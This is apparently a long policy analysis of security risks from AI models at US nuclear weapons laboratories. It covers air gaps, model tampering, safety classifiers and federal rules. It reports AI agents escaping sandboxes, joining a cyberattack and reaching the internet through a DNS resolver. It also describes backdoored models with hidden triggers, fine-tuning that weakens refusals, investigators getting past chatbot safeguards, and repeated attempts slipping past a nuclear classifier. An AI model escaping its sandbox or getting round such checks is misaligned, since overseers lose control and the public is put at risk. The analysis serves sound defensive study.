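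NNSA is making its own closed network larger, however. Williams (2026) said in *Remarks at SW21* in May 2026 that the agency was connecting Amazon's AI and cloud software to supercomputers inside the weapons laboratories. The combined system can stay off the public internet, but it will have more sites and administrators than one isolated machine. An insider, or a spy with a stolen login, may be able to reach more than they could on that one machine.

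The American separation between open and closed systems seems to have held so far. In early 2026 hackers got into Cloud One, an Air Force platform for logistics, maintenance and personnel data, but did not reach classified systems, according to a person quoted in the Associated Press's *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). The government might keep a loss of classified data secret, so the absence of public cases is only moderately reassuring. On this evidence, Wentz's argument is strong for unclassified research and the companies' own secrets, but much weaker for weapons data on Venado.

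### When theft looks like preparation for an attack

Wentz also worries that the United States could misinterpret a break-in. If a foreign group enters a laboratory system to steal a commercial AI model, and the same system supports nuclear work, US officials may conclude that the group was scouting nuclear systems and retaliate more strongly than they would over stolen software. The foreign government, knowing that it wanted only the model, might then see the retaliation as unprovoked and respond in turn.

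| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A foreign group breaks into a laboratory system | Documented several times |
| The system holds both commercial AI secrets and nuclear-related work | Plausible on shared research platforms, but no public case |
| Investigators can't tell which of these the group wanted | Plausible, because a stolen file rarely reveals the thief's purpose |
| Officials treat the break-in as scouting of nuclear systems | Conjecture |
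| The United States retaliates much more strongly | Conjecture, and the known responses have been mild |
| The other government hits back | Conjecture |

The best evidence against the later steps is how the government has responded to real intrusions. In August 2026 the Justice Department disclosed that hackers had broken into three unnamed Department of Energy laboratories in September 2024. The Chinese firm that ran the hacking platforms allegedly worked for China's military and its civilian intelligence agency, according to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. American officials could easily have suspected nuclear spying. The government's announced response, almost two years after the break-ins, was to seize internet domains the hackers used.

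That case unfolded in peacetime, when investigators had months to work out what had happened. During a military crisis, officials might have only hours and would be more inclined to assume the worst. There may also have been secret responses. So the mild responses on the public record make the argument less likely to be correct but do not refute it.

Wentz's two arguments are also in tension. If thieves look for the weakest defences, they have little reason to steal a commercial model from a nuclear laboratory when the model's developer keeps another copy. The one model known to be on Venado, o3, is probably too old to be worth stealing. A misreading is more likely on an unclassified platform that holds both a company's newest model and a laboratory's data.

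Wentz adds that the prospect of a harsh response could deter some intruders. That works only if they know what they are breaking into. The groups behind the SharePoint attacks hit hundreds of organisations, so some groups may have learned only afterwards that the NNSA was among their victims.

### A faulty model that outsiders can't inspect

An air gap also shuts out the people most likely to notice that a model is misbehaving. The developer can't see the logs, and independent researchers can't test the system.

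Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that monitors Livermore, worries mainly about ordinary mistakes. The Genesis Mission includes plans to use AI for safety paperwork at nuclear facilities. If a model overlooks a hazard or relies on an outdated record, a supervisor might approve a dangerous job or workers might wear the wrong protective equipment. Local residents normally learn about such risks from safety analyses and regulators' records. They would find it much harder to challenge a conclusion based on classified data or a company's proprietary software.

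Officials reply that people will stay in charge. Williams writes that AI can support, "but never replace", the expertise and accountability of human decision-makers. This argument depends on people checking the model's work properly. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for nuclear limits. In the group's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. He is writing about leaders in a crisis, but an engineer with many forms to approve could make the same mistake.

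The risk varies with the task. A bad input file may crash the physics code or fail an automatic check, but a safety analysis that omits a hazard can look complete to anyone who doesn't know the building. Tri-Valley CAREs cites no case in which an AI system caused such an error at a laboratory. Its argument is still strong for safety paperwork, where an overlooked mistake can injure someone.

Someone could also tamper with a model before delivery. A laboratory can't work out what a model will do by reading billions of weights. Researchers have trained language models to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and found that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove the hidden behaviour. An intruder or dishonest employee at an AI company could use the same method. Comparing the delivered file with the company's copy could reveal a change made on the way to Los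 Alamos, but not one made during training.

A tampered model on an isolated machine would have trouble sending secrets out, so sabotage is the more realistic danger. The model might, for example, introduce small errors into one kind of simulation. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and was discovered in 2010, showed that sabotage software can work on machines with no internet connection.

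No public report describes a national laboratory receiving a tampered frontier model. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) explains that the order requires the department to follow supply-chain security rules. Such rules can help establish who made and handled a model, but they can't rule out a hidden trigger. The argument for this risk is based on what is technically possible, and nobody has enough data to estimate how likely it is.

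### Agents that overstepped their limits in 2026

There is much more evidence that a model can pursue a task in ways its developer has forbidden. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be closed off from other systems. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. The company admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every run in which models used tools, and announced wider monitoring and stronger isolation.

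Another incident occurred on 20 September, while OpenAI was testing an agent on a search task without internet access. The agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It sent at least 20, including "What is the capital of France", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. A reviewer acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

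Some of these incidents are better evidence about the tests than about the models. The earlier escapes by OpenAI's models happened with safeguards deliberately lowered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company mistakenly left the model with internet access, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). But OpenAI had already tightened its controls before the September escape, and models from Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been involved in breaches.

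These incidents don't show that o3 has misbehaved on Venado, where, as far as is publicly known, staff mostly type questions to it. The risk is greater when a model can act, as it could for Aires Tide. An agent on a classified machine can't escape to the internet, but it may need a login, shared storage and the job scheduler. Any of these could give it an unexpected route to other users' files, just as the DNS resolver became a route to the chatbot. The agent might overwrite results, waste computing time or show secrets to people who are cleared but have no need to know them.

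Long tasks make an AI agent's failures harder to find in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work for long periods. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. A laboratory could have the same problem if it tests an agent on short jobs and then lets it manage a campaign of 1,800 simulations.

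Outsiders would also be less likely to learn of an incident on Venado. OpenAI published its account of the September escape within five days. The research firm Transluce separately found evidence that one of OpenAI's agents may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. Outside researchers could not do similar research on Venado's logs, and a report on an incident there might be classified.

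Escaped agents could also make the misreading Wentz describes more likely. Kahn reports that some of the unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents affected government websites in the United States and Australia. If an agent had probed an NNSA system instead, investigators might at first have suspected a foreign government.

### Faster weapons and the arms race

NNSA plans to field new weapons within five years instead of ten or more, and Williams said in May 2026 that a special team aims to provide two new nuclear capabilities by 2028. The agency expected to spend $600 million on AI in its programmes that year. Many arms control specialists think rivals will respond with new weapons, leaving every country less safe.

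Williams argues that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, centred on advanced science and manufacturing, rather than an arms race. On this view, being able to field new weapons quickly discourages rivals from developing novel ones, because a new weapon gives them an advantage only until the United States catches up.

The B61-12 bomb illustrates Williams's point. The programme began in 2008 and produced its first finished bomb in 2021. If answering a rival's new weapon also took 13 years, the rival could keep its advantage for more than a decade. A five-year programme would cut that period by more than half.

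This reasoning works best if NNSA keeps the ability to build new weapons without using it, but Williams wants to use it. The same speech called for new weapons "at a pace that our enemies cannot hope to match". Whatever Washington calls the contest, military planners in Russia and China would presumably prepare for those weapons.

The Stimson Center's *Reconsider Nuclear Modernization Plans* describes the usual objection. A country that learns its rival is rapidly developing weapons that could defeat its defences feels it has to do the same. Its alternatives are to negotiate or to consider attacking before the new weapons are ready, and faster development leaves less time to negotiate. The Stimson Center's *Gambling on Armageddon* adds that weapons meant for fighting and winning a nuclear war lower the threshold for using them. This directly challenges Williams, who wants "prompt, precise,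 and proportional" weapons, particularly for regional conflicts.

In the Arms Control Association's July 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball said that a "qualitative nuclear arms race is already underway". This race to build better weapons, rather than more of them, is close to what Williams calls a capabilities race. The two disagree more about whether it makes anyone safer. Kimball argues that every nuclear-armed country already has more than enough weapons to meet its own deterrence requirements.

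The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the disagreement to whether anyone can win a nuclear war. If victory is possible, China's growing arsenal is weakening the United States, which should build more weapons even though it is badly prepared for the arms race that might follow. If nobody can win, the existing American arsenal has lost none of its power, and the case for new weapons is much weaker.

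Defenders of the programme reject the claim that American actions drive the race. Payne (2026), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing*, calls it part of a "blame America first" way of thinking. Williams points out that the United States paused its modernisation for a long time after the Cold War and its rivals did not pause theirs. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which other countries only react to Washington.

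But Williams also says that rivals' growing arsenals leave the United States "no choice" but to counter them. If Washington reacts to Moscow and Beijing, they probably react to Washington too. American worries about China's build-up, along with Russia's war in Ukraine, helped prevent an extension of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons. It expired in February 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

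Rivals have more reason to hold back if they believe the United States would hold back in return. Treaties and inspections could convince them of this. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* recommends pursuing agreements with Russia and China while considering a larger and more varied arsenal. But New START has no successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Without new limits, the critics are probably right that faster American weapons programmes will encourage rivals to speed up theirs.

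AI's part in this is still small, since nobody has shown that a model can shorten a warhead programme. A warhead designed more quickly would still need plutonium and uranium parts, and Williams's speech lists several of the factories and production lines for those parts as unfinished. Over the next few years, AI is therefore more likely to increase the number of new designs than the number of warheads.

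### Discoveries that can also do harm

Bahrad Sokhansanj, a scholar at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, worries about what the Genesis Mission might discover. Much of the science the Department of Energy wants to speed up is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful applications. Scientific American gives the example of particle accelerators, which can reveal how particles behave inside a weapon. Biology is a bigger worry, because research meant to cure disease could also suggest how to make a more dangerous pathogen. Sokhansanj wants the department to spend some of the mission's resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity, so that hackers can't release such discoveries.

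Foreign governments are already trying to steal unclassified research. Russian hackers spent the year to July 2026 targeting nuclear scientists, defence contractors and government employees, as Lyngaas (2026) reports in *New warnings that Russian operatives are targeting the emails*. Opening a message on a vulnerable email system was enough to let the hackers take three months of the victim's correspondence. The security firm Proofpoint thinks one aim was to learn how far American fusion research had advanced. Fusion research shares some physics with nuclear weapons, so a thief could gain something of military value without accessing a classified machine.

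Civilian research can also benefit weapons work. Livermore leads 10 Genesis projects and takes part in 19 others, according to Tri-Valley CAREs. Several, including work on laser experiments and fusion targets, overlap with facilities and skills that support the laboratory's weapons mission. The group wants the laboratory to disclose each project's connections to weapons work.

Under US law, information about how to design a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment it exists, even if a civilian scientist discovers it. Dangerous biology has no equivalent category, so an unexpected result may stay open until somebody recognises the danger and decides to restrict it. If AI produces results faster, reviewers will have more of these decisions to make and less time for each.

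Federal rules on dual-use and enhanced-pathogen research were also incomplete when the Genesis Mission began. A presidential order in May 2025 had told the White House science office to replace the existing policy, but Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote that December that several of the changes were unfinished. They also pointed to a gap in enforcement. Federal rules clearly apply to federally funded research, but it is less clear what happens when a private scientist combines a federal AI model or dataset with independent laboratory work.

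The argument is more convincing for biology than for weapons physics, where secrecy rules are older and much stricter. It is still a forecast, since no dangerous discovery from the Genesis Mission is publicly known to have leaked. Restricting too much would also hinder researchers, who need open results to develop vaccines and treatments.

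## Safeguards and the tests made of them

The weapons laboratories keep a model on a closed network, limit who can use it, follow federal security rules and leave decisions to people. The limits that the developer trained into the model also remain. Most of these safeguards have not been publicly tested. The published tests cover models that companies offer to the public, which run under very different conditions from o3 on Venado.

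### What the air gap stops

An air gap keeps anyone on the internet from reaching the machine and keeps a misbehaving model from sending secrets out. Williams adds that when the laboratories load a model onto their isolated computers, its outputs are available only to the US government.

People still carry new software, published papers and model weights in across the air gap by hand, and carry some results out. Someone with the authority to judge what is secret has to check each result before it leaves. Language models make this check harder because they produce a lot of text, and a paragraph can reveal a secret fact without copying a line from any secret document.

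The gap also doesn't protect against a threat that is already inside. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive and secure government systems within hours, during a test with American intelligence agencies. The official added that this didn't mean the model could have exploited them in that time. The story doesn't say that NNSA's systems were among those tested. Still, it suggests that very secure systems contain flaws and are safe partly because attackers can't reach them. A model installed on such a system can already reach it from inside. o3 is much weaker than Mythos at this kind of work, so the risk on Venado is probably small today, but it would grow with each upgrade.

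The meaning of "isolated" is also changing. A single air-gapped machine has no cable to the outside, which staff can check by looking. NNSA's classified cloud connects many sites, and NNSA says it gives them shared tools "while maintaining boundaries". Boundaries between cloud customers are mostly software settings, such as which account can open which folder. A wrong setting could expose one site's data to another, though it wouldn't put weapons data on the internet.

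There is some pressure to connect more. According to FedScoop, Williams told the Amazon event in June that silos leave an organisation with slower technology than industry has. Williams also described NNSA's job in the Genesis Mission as running "the dark side" of it while protecting the agency's assets. Both aims are reasonable, but every new connection makes those assets harder to protect.

Los Alamos has not published a test of Venado's isolation. It would have good reasons to keep one secret.

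### Checking the file that arrives

According to Vox, an OpenAI representative brought o3 to Los Alamos under armed guard. Guards protect the company against theft of the weights, but the laboratory worries that someone might have changed the file before it arrived.

The usual check is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Common hashes are 256 bits long whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. The company calculates the hash before the file leaves and sends it to the laboratory by a separate route. Laboratory staff carry the file across the air gap, calculate the hash again and compare the two. If someone changed the weights on the way, the hashes won't match. Nobody can realistically make a tampered file with the same hash as the original.

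The check also has to cover the software that runs the model, because a thief or saboteur could alter that software without changing the weights. Staff should repeat the check after installation, because administrators, and perhaps agents, can then write to the storage that holds the file.

A matching hash does not rule out tampering during training. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has said publicly which checks it made, though it would be surprising if they had skipped the hash comparison, which is easy and routine.

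### Who can see which secrets

Staff need a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's highest, and a work-related reason to see secret Restricted Data. Clearances keep out people who have failed a background check, but they don't stop a cleared employee who turns to spying or an honest one whose login somebody has stolen.

A model can weaken the need-to-know rule without anyone intending it. Suppose an engineer at Sandia asks a question, and the model searches a store of reports from all three laboratories. If the search runs under the model's own account, which can open every report, the answer may contain facts from a report that the engineer isn't allowed to read. Running each search with the permissions of the person who asked prevents this, because the model can't retrieve reports that are closed to that person.

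That works for documents the model looks up, but not for facts it learned in training. It also needs care with agents, which may start jobs and write files long after the person who gave the order has gone home. Each action should run with that person's permissions and be logged. Los Alamos hasn't described how Venado handles any of this.

### The rules now in force

The White House rewrote the main federal rules in June 2026. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI across the military, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems. It covers Venado because federal law counts computers that handle classified information as national security systems, and the memorandum is addressed to the Secretary of Energy, among others. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), signed a week later, deals with the cybersecurity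 of these systems.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis order, November 2025 | The platform must meet classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards; the department must vet outside users | Tests of AI models and limits on what agents may do |
| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable; no company may disable or materially change a system without approval | Most details, which later policies are to supply |
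| NSPM-12, 12 June 2026 | National security systems must meet or exceed federal cybersecurity standards | How a model behaves once staff have installed it |

NSPM-12 matters to the weapons laboratories partly because contractors run them. National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) explains that the rules bind contractors that operate national security systems for an agency, and that these systems must meet NIST standards unless the interagency Committee on National Security Systems specifies otherwise. The rules go further than NIST's voluntary guide to supercomputer security, published in May. The memorandum also gives the National Security Agency more authority and replaces directives from 1990 and 2022, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security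 Systems* (2026).

NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor how a system operates and what it produces, and to take corrective action. The company could do much of that on a cloud service, but on Venado the laboratory has to do it alone. The laboratory therefore meets the definition only if its own staff read the logs and can stop a job quickly.

The memorandum is strictest about suppliers. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that "our men and women depend on", degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as one of the main points. Agency heads must end the contracts of any company that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, but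 must report each one to the White House within 30 days. A laboratory that had built its tools around one company's model might need such an exception while it replaced that model.

Some of the memorandum's other instructions conflict with isolation. By early October 2026 the Secretary of Energy and the heads of the defence and intelligence agencies were to start joint exchanges of data and models that users can reach from several closed networks. These exchanges would spare agencies a lot of duplicated work, but they would also bring models, and possibly what they had learned from secret documents, closer to people whom the original owner never cleared.

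The memorandum left much of the detail to documents it ordered for later. A policy for governing AI on national security systems and a classified annex were due by 3 September. Standard methods for testing such systems were due a month later, to be published only "where appropriate". The Department of Energy's existing orders on clearances, secret documents and computer security still apply to anything on a classified machine, but the department does not appear to have published a rule specifically for AI models on those machines.

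The security requirements in the order that launched the Genesis Mission are narrow relative to its ambitions. The order, published in the Federal Register, directs the department to write uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity for outside partners, and to vet everyone who wants to use the platform. It also calls for AI agents to explore designs and automate research, but sets no limit on what they may do unsupervised and requires no test of a model before staff connect it to secret data. The department can add such requirements itself, and its February list of research problems called for red-teaming in some of the most sensitive cases.

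The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, thinks the June rules are a step backwards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC mostly objects to the rules on surveillance and government data, which have little to do with simulating warheads. The memorandum's repeal of earlier rules matters more for nuclear weapons.

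### Launch decisions and everything before them

NSPM-11 rescinded President Joe Biden's memorandum on AI and national security (NSM-25) "and associated guidance". That guidance, from October 2024, had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from any step critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The public text of the new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

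I don't think this means the policy has changed. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In September 2026 Williams wrote that decisions on using nuclear weapons are "reserved for the President alone", and separated them from designing and building warheads, where Williams thinks AI belongs. Williams acknowledged reports that several AI models had been quick to launch nuclear weapons in simulated war games. The classified annex may also deal with the subject. But a detailed public prohibition is gone, and outsiders can now read only a general statement by Congress and officials' assurances.

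A rule about the launch decision also covers only the last step. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough. AI can shape intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the advice that reaches decision-makers, and a president with minutes to decide may have no choice but to rely on it. The group wants every nuclear-armed country to hold independent fail-safe reviews, which periodically examine how its weapons could go off by accident or without authority, and to extend them to cover AI.

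The argument is strong for early warning but weaker for the work the laboratories have made public. An engineer given a bad design for a payload structure has weeks to notice, and a simulation or drop test may expose the fault. Still, the principle that AI supports experts depends on how well the experts check its work. The most concrete public example of such checking is the approval step for Livermore's design agents, but the researchers there didn't measure how often the person approved a bad plan.

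A laboratory could measure this cheaply by giving engineers 100 input files written by a model, ten with a planted physical error, and recording how many errors the engineers catch and how long they take. If they caught nine at first and five after a month of using the model, automation bias would be a better explanation than lack of skill.

### Guardrails the company can't watch

Williams says the laboratories licensed their commercial model with "guardrails" specially configured for national security. Neither Williams nor NNSA has said what the configuration changed. It may well have loosened some limits, because a public chatbot should refuse many nuclear weapons questions that are ordinary work at Los Alamos.

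The Pentagon has asked OpenAI for looser limits. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, a news site, obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the document is a draft. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that it was the signed version, then withdrew the statement a few hours later. It is therefore unclear whether this version was signed, but even a draft would show what the Pentagon wanted. NNSA is a different customer and may have asked for something else.

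OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says its technology on the Pentagon's classified network may not be used for mass surveillance inside the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically. The company argues that these limits are easier to enforce than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's, because the model stays in a cloud. OpenAI runs its own checks there and can update them, and its cleared staff stay involved. The contract also refers to surveillance and weapons law as it stood at signing, so a later change in the law shouldn't loosen the terms.

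The Los Alamos arrangement is nearly the opposite, since the laboratory holds the weights on a machine the company can't reach. Neither party has published its contract, so the right-hand column of this table is inferred from how an isolated machine works.

| Protection | Pentagon cloud, as OpenAI describes it | Isolated laboratory machine (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Remain, and OpenAI can supply a new version | Remain, unless the laboratory fine-tunes the model |
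| Programs that check conversations | OpenAI runs and updates them | The laboratory has to run them and carry in any updates |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | Take part in the deployment | Can take part if the laboratory lets them in |
| Ending the contract | OpenAI can stop the service | The weights keep working until the laboratory deletes them |

By OpenAI's own reasoning, its limits are harder to enforce at Los Alamos. Trained refusals are the protection most likely to still work on an air-gapped network, but researchers have found that a modest amount of fine-tuning can weaken them, even when the training examples are harmless. If the laboratory fine-tuned o3 on its own reports, it might accidentally remove some of these refusals.

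OpenAI instead has the review of use cases that it promised in January 2025. This review happens before the work starts, so it depends on the laboratory describing its plans fully and can't catch a use that changes later. OpenAI's strongest remaining leverage is probably its ability to withhold the next model.

A laboratory is much less likely than the Pentagon to cross OpenAI's lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because simulating the nuclear stockpile involves neither. Those lines don't forbid help with designing new warheads, the use that arms control groups object to most. Any limit on that would have to come from OpenAI's review of use cases, and the company hasn't published such a limit.

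The June memorandum complicates the cloud approach. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety checks on the Pentagon's network and could end the contract if the government broke the terms. A little over three months later, the White House told agencies to make sure that no company could prevent the use of such a system or materially change it without approval. An update that makes a checking program block more requests could count as a material change. The two texts may be compatible if OpenAI tells the Pentagon about each update and gets its consent, but OpenAI would then no longer have full discretion. Running a model on an isolated machine automatically satisfies the government's rule, but it also gives the company the least control.

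### A classifier for nuclear conversations

The public safeguard with the clearest numbers is a classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA to find conversations in which a user of Claude may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic runs it on a share of the public's conversations.

NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. They used that work to write a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons development from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier. NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic data. Anthropic generated hundreds of prompts based on NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier, and sent NNSA the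 results. NNSA checked the labels, and the two repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios reported that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

These figures together reveal the make-up of the test. All the mistakes were missed harmful prompts, and mistakes made up 3.8% of the total. If $p$ is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

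$$0.052 \times p = 0.038, \qquad p \approx 0.73$$

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, while harmful conversations in real use are very rare. The test included few harmless prompts, about 80 if there were 300 in all. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of 80. So zero false alarms in the test is compatible with a rate of 3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

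In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, when events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the headlines. Anthropic fixed this by having another system summarise several flagged conversations together, which gave it enough context to recognise them as harmless. Anthropic has said that the classifier performed well, but hasn't published how many conversations it has flagged or what share of them were false alarms.

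The best evidence that the nuclear classifier works outside the laboratory came by chance. Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier caught the prompts. The test was blind, which strengthens the evidence, but the testers weren't trying to get past a nuclear classifier. Somebody who knew about it would disguise the questions.

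Such a person could also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the safeguard, 13 attempts would give a 50% chance of at least one success. But most of the other attempts would raise alarms, giving Anthropic roughly a dozen warnings about the same account. The safeguard's success would then depend on how quickly someone acted on the first few.

### The argument over whether it protects anything

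A more basic objection is that there is nothing to protect. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies. Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and doesn't need a classifier to stop it. In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) had asked whether the classifier would work.

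Khlaaf's premise about Restricted Data is probably right. Anthropic should not have such information, and the laboratories' complaint that commercial models fall short on their problems supports the premise. But the conclusion follows only if secrets are the main thing a would-be weapon builder lacks. A model can explain published physics, find mistakes in someone's calculations, translate foreign papers and suggest suppliers. None of that requires secret information, and a small team with few experts might need it badly. NNSA, which does know the secrets, tested Claude for a year and thought the danger real enough to write a list of warning signs.

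Measuring how much further people get with the model than with ordinary sources would settle this, but neither side has published that measurement. NNSA couldn't publish a realistic version because the result would show which steps are hard.

At the weapons laboratories, staff can give a model real secrets to read, and NNSA wants to train models on them. Khlaaf's argument for not worrying about Claude implies that a stolen copy of a model trained on those secrets would be a concern.

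Anthropic's classifier wouldn't help much on Venado, even if the laboratory had a copy, because it flags conversations about developing nuclear weapons, which are part of users' normal work there. To find a dishonest user, a monitor would have to compare each question with the user's assigned work. For example, a metallurgist could be expected to ask about plutonium, but a sudden question from the same person about the arming system of a different warhead would deserve a closer look.

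### Four public chatbots in November's GAO report

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether public chatbots without secret information can still help someone do harm. The test covered conventional attacks, so it doesn't directly address Khlaaf's point, but it is the most independent recent test of company guardrails. The report is dated 16 October 2026 and became public on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

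In the spring, GAO's investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to planning a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to planning an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point. The investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate.

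The safeguards did slow the investigators. One company reviewed more than 300 of their prompts and found that its model had refused about a third and steered another third towards something safer. The companies' monitoring seems to have worked less well than their models' refusals. Only one company suspended an investigator's account, and only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and the investigators couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

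One plan proposed a date when the intended event wasn't taking place, and others included inaccurate maps or ignored physical barriers. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI objected that the report didn't always separate these from what ChatGPT supplied. Anthropic objected that GAO never compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, a comparison also missing from the nuclear debate. GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful, and that one test per chatbot is too few for statistics or for ranking them.

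None of this weakens the main finding, since one success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. All the companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. That is a fair sign of progress, but replaying old requests makes the new model look safer than it is, because a determined user would have changed them after each refusal.

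The tests were run on public services that the companies monitored, and testers still got past the models' trained refusals within a working day or two. On an isolated laboratory machine, the refusals would be no stronger and the company couldn't see the attempts, so a laboratory has reason not to rely on refusals alone. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can fail. At Los Alamos, the other protections are the clearances, the logs and the people who read them.

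### Sharing scientific data with outsiders

The outer, unclassified systems also need safeguards, since most break-ins have happened there. CSIS proposes a rigorous approval process and an identity check for anyone who joins the American Science Cloud, a planned platform for sharing scientific data among government, companies and universities. The most sensitive information would stay in the laboratories. CSIS also wants Congress to renew a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Finally, it wants the government to classify frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would entitle them to more federal warnings and help after an attack.

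The government has since adopted parts of this. The Genesis order requires vetting and access rules for outside partners. NSPM-11 directs several agencies, including the Department of Energy, to form partnerships with AI companies, which may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. These partnerships cover much of what CSIS hoped to gain from the critical infrastructure label, but companies can decline to take part.

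Keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories is the strongest of the proposals, because data that universities never hold can't be stolen from them. However, outside researchers couldn't then train models on the data directly. Federated training could lessen this problem, although the weights that leave the laboratory may still reveal some of the training data.

Approval and identity checks keep out strangers, but not a group like Silk Typhoon, which could use keys and accounts stolen from people who had already passed them. The platform would also need to limit what each account can reach and how much it can download, and to alert someone when a member who normally opens a few files a week starts copying thousands.
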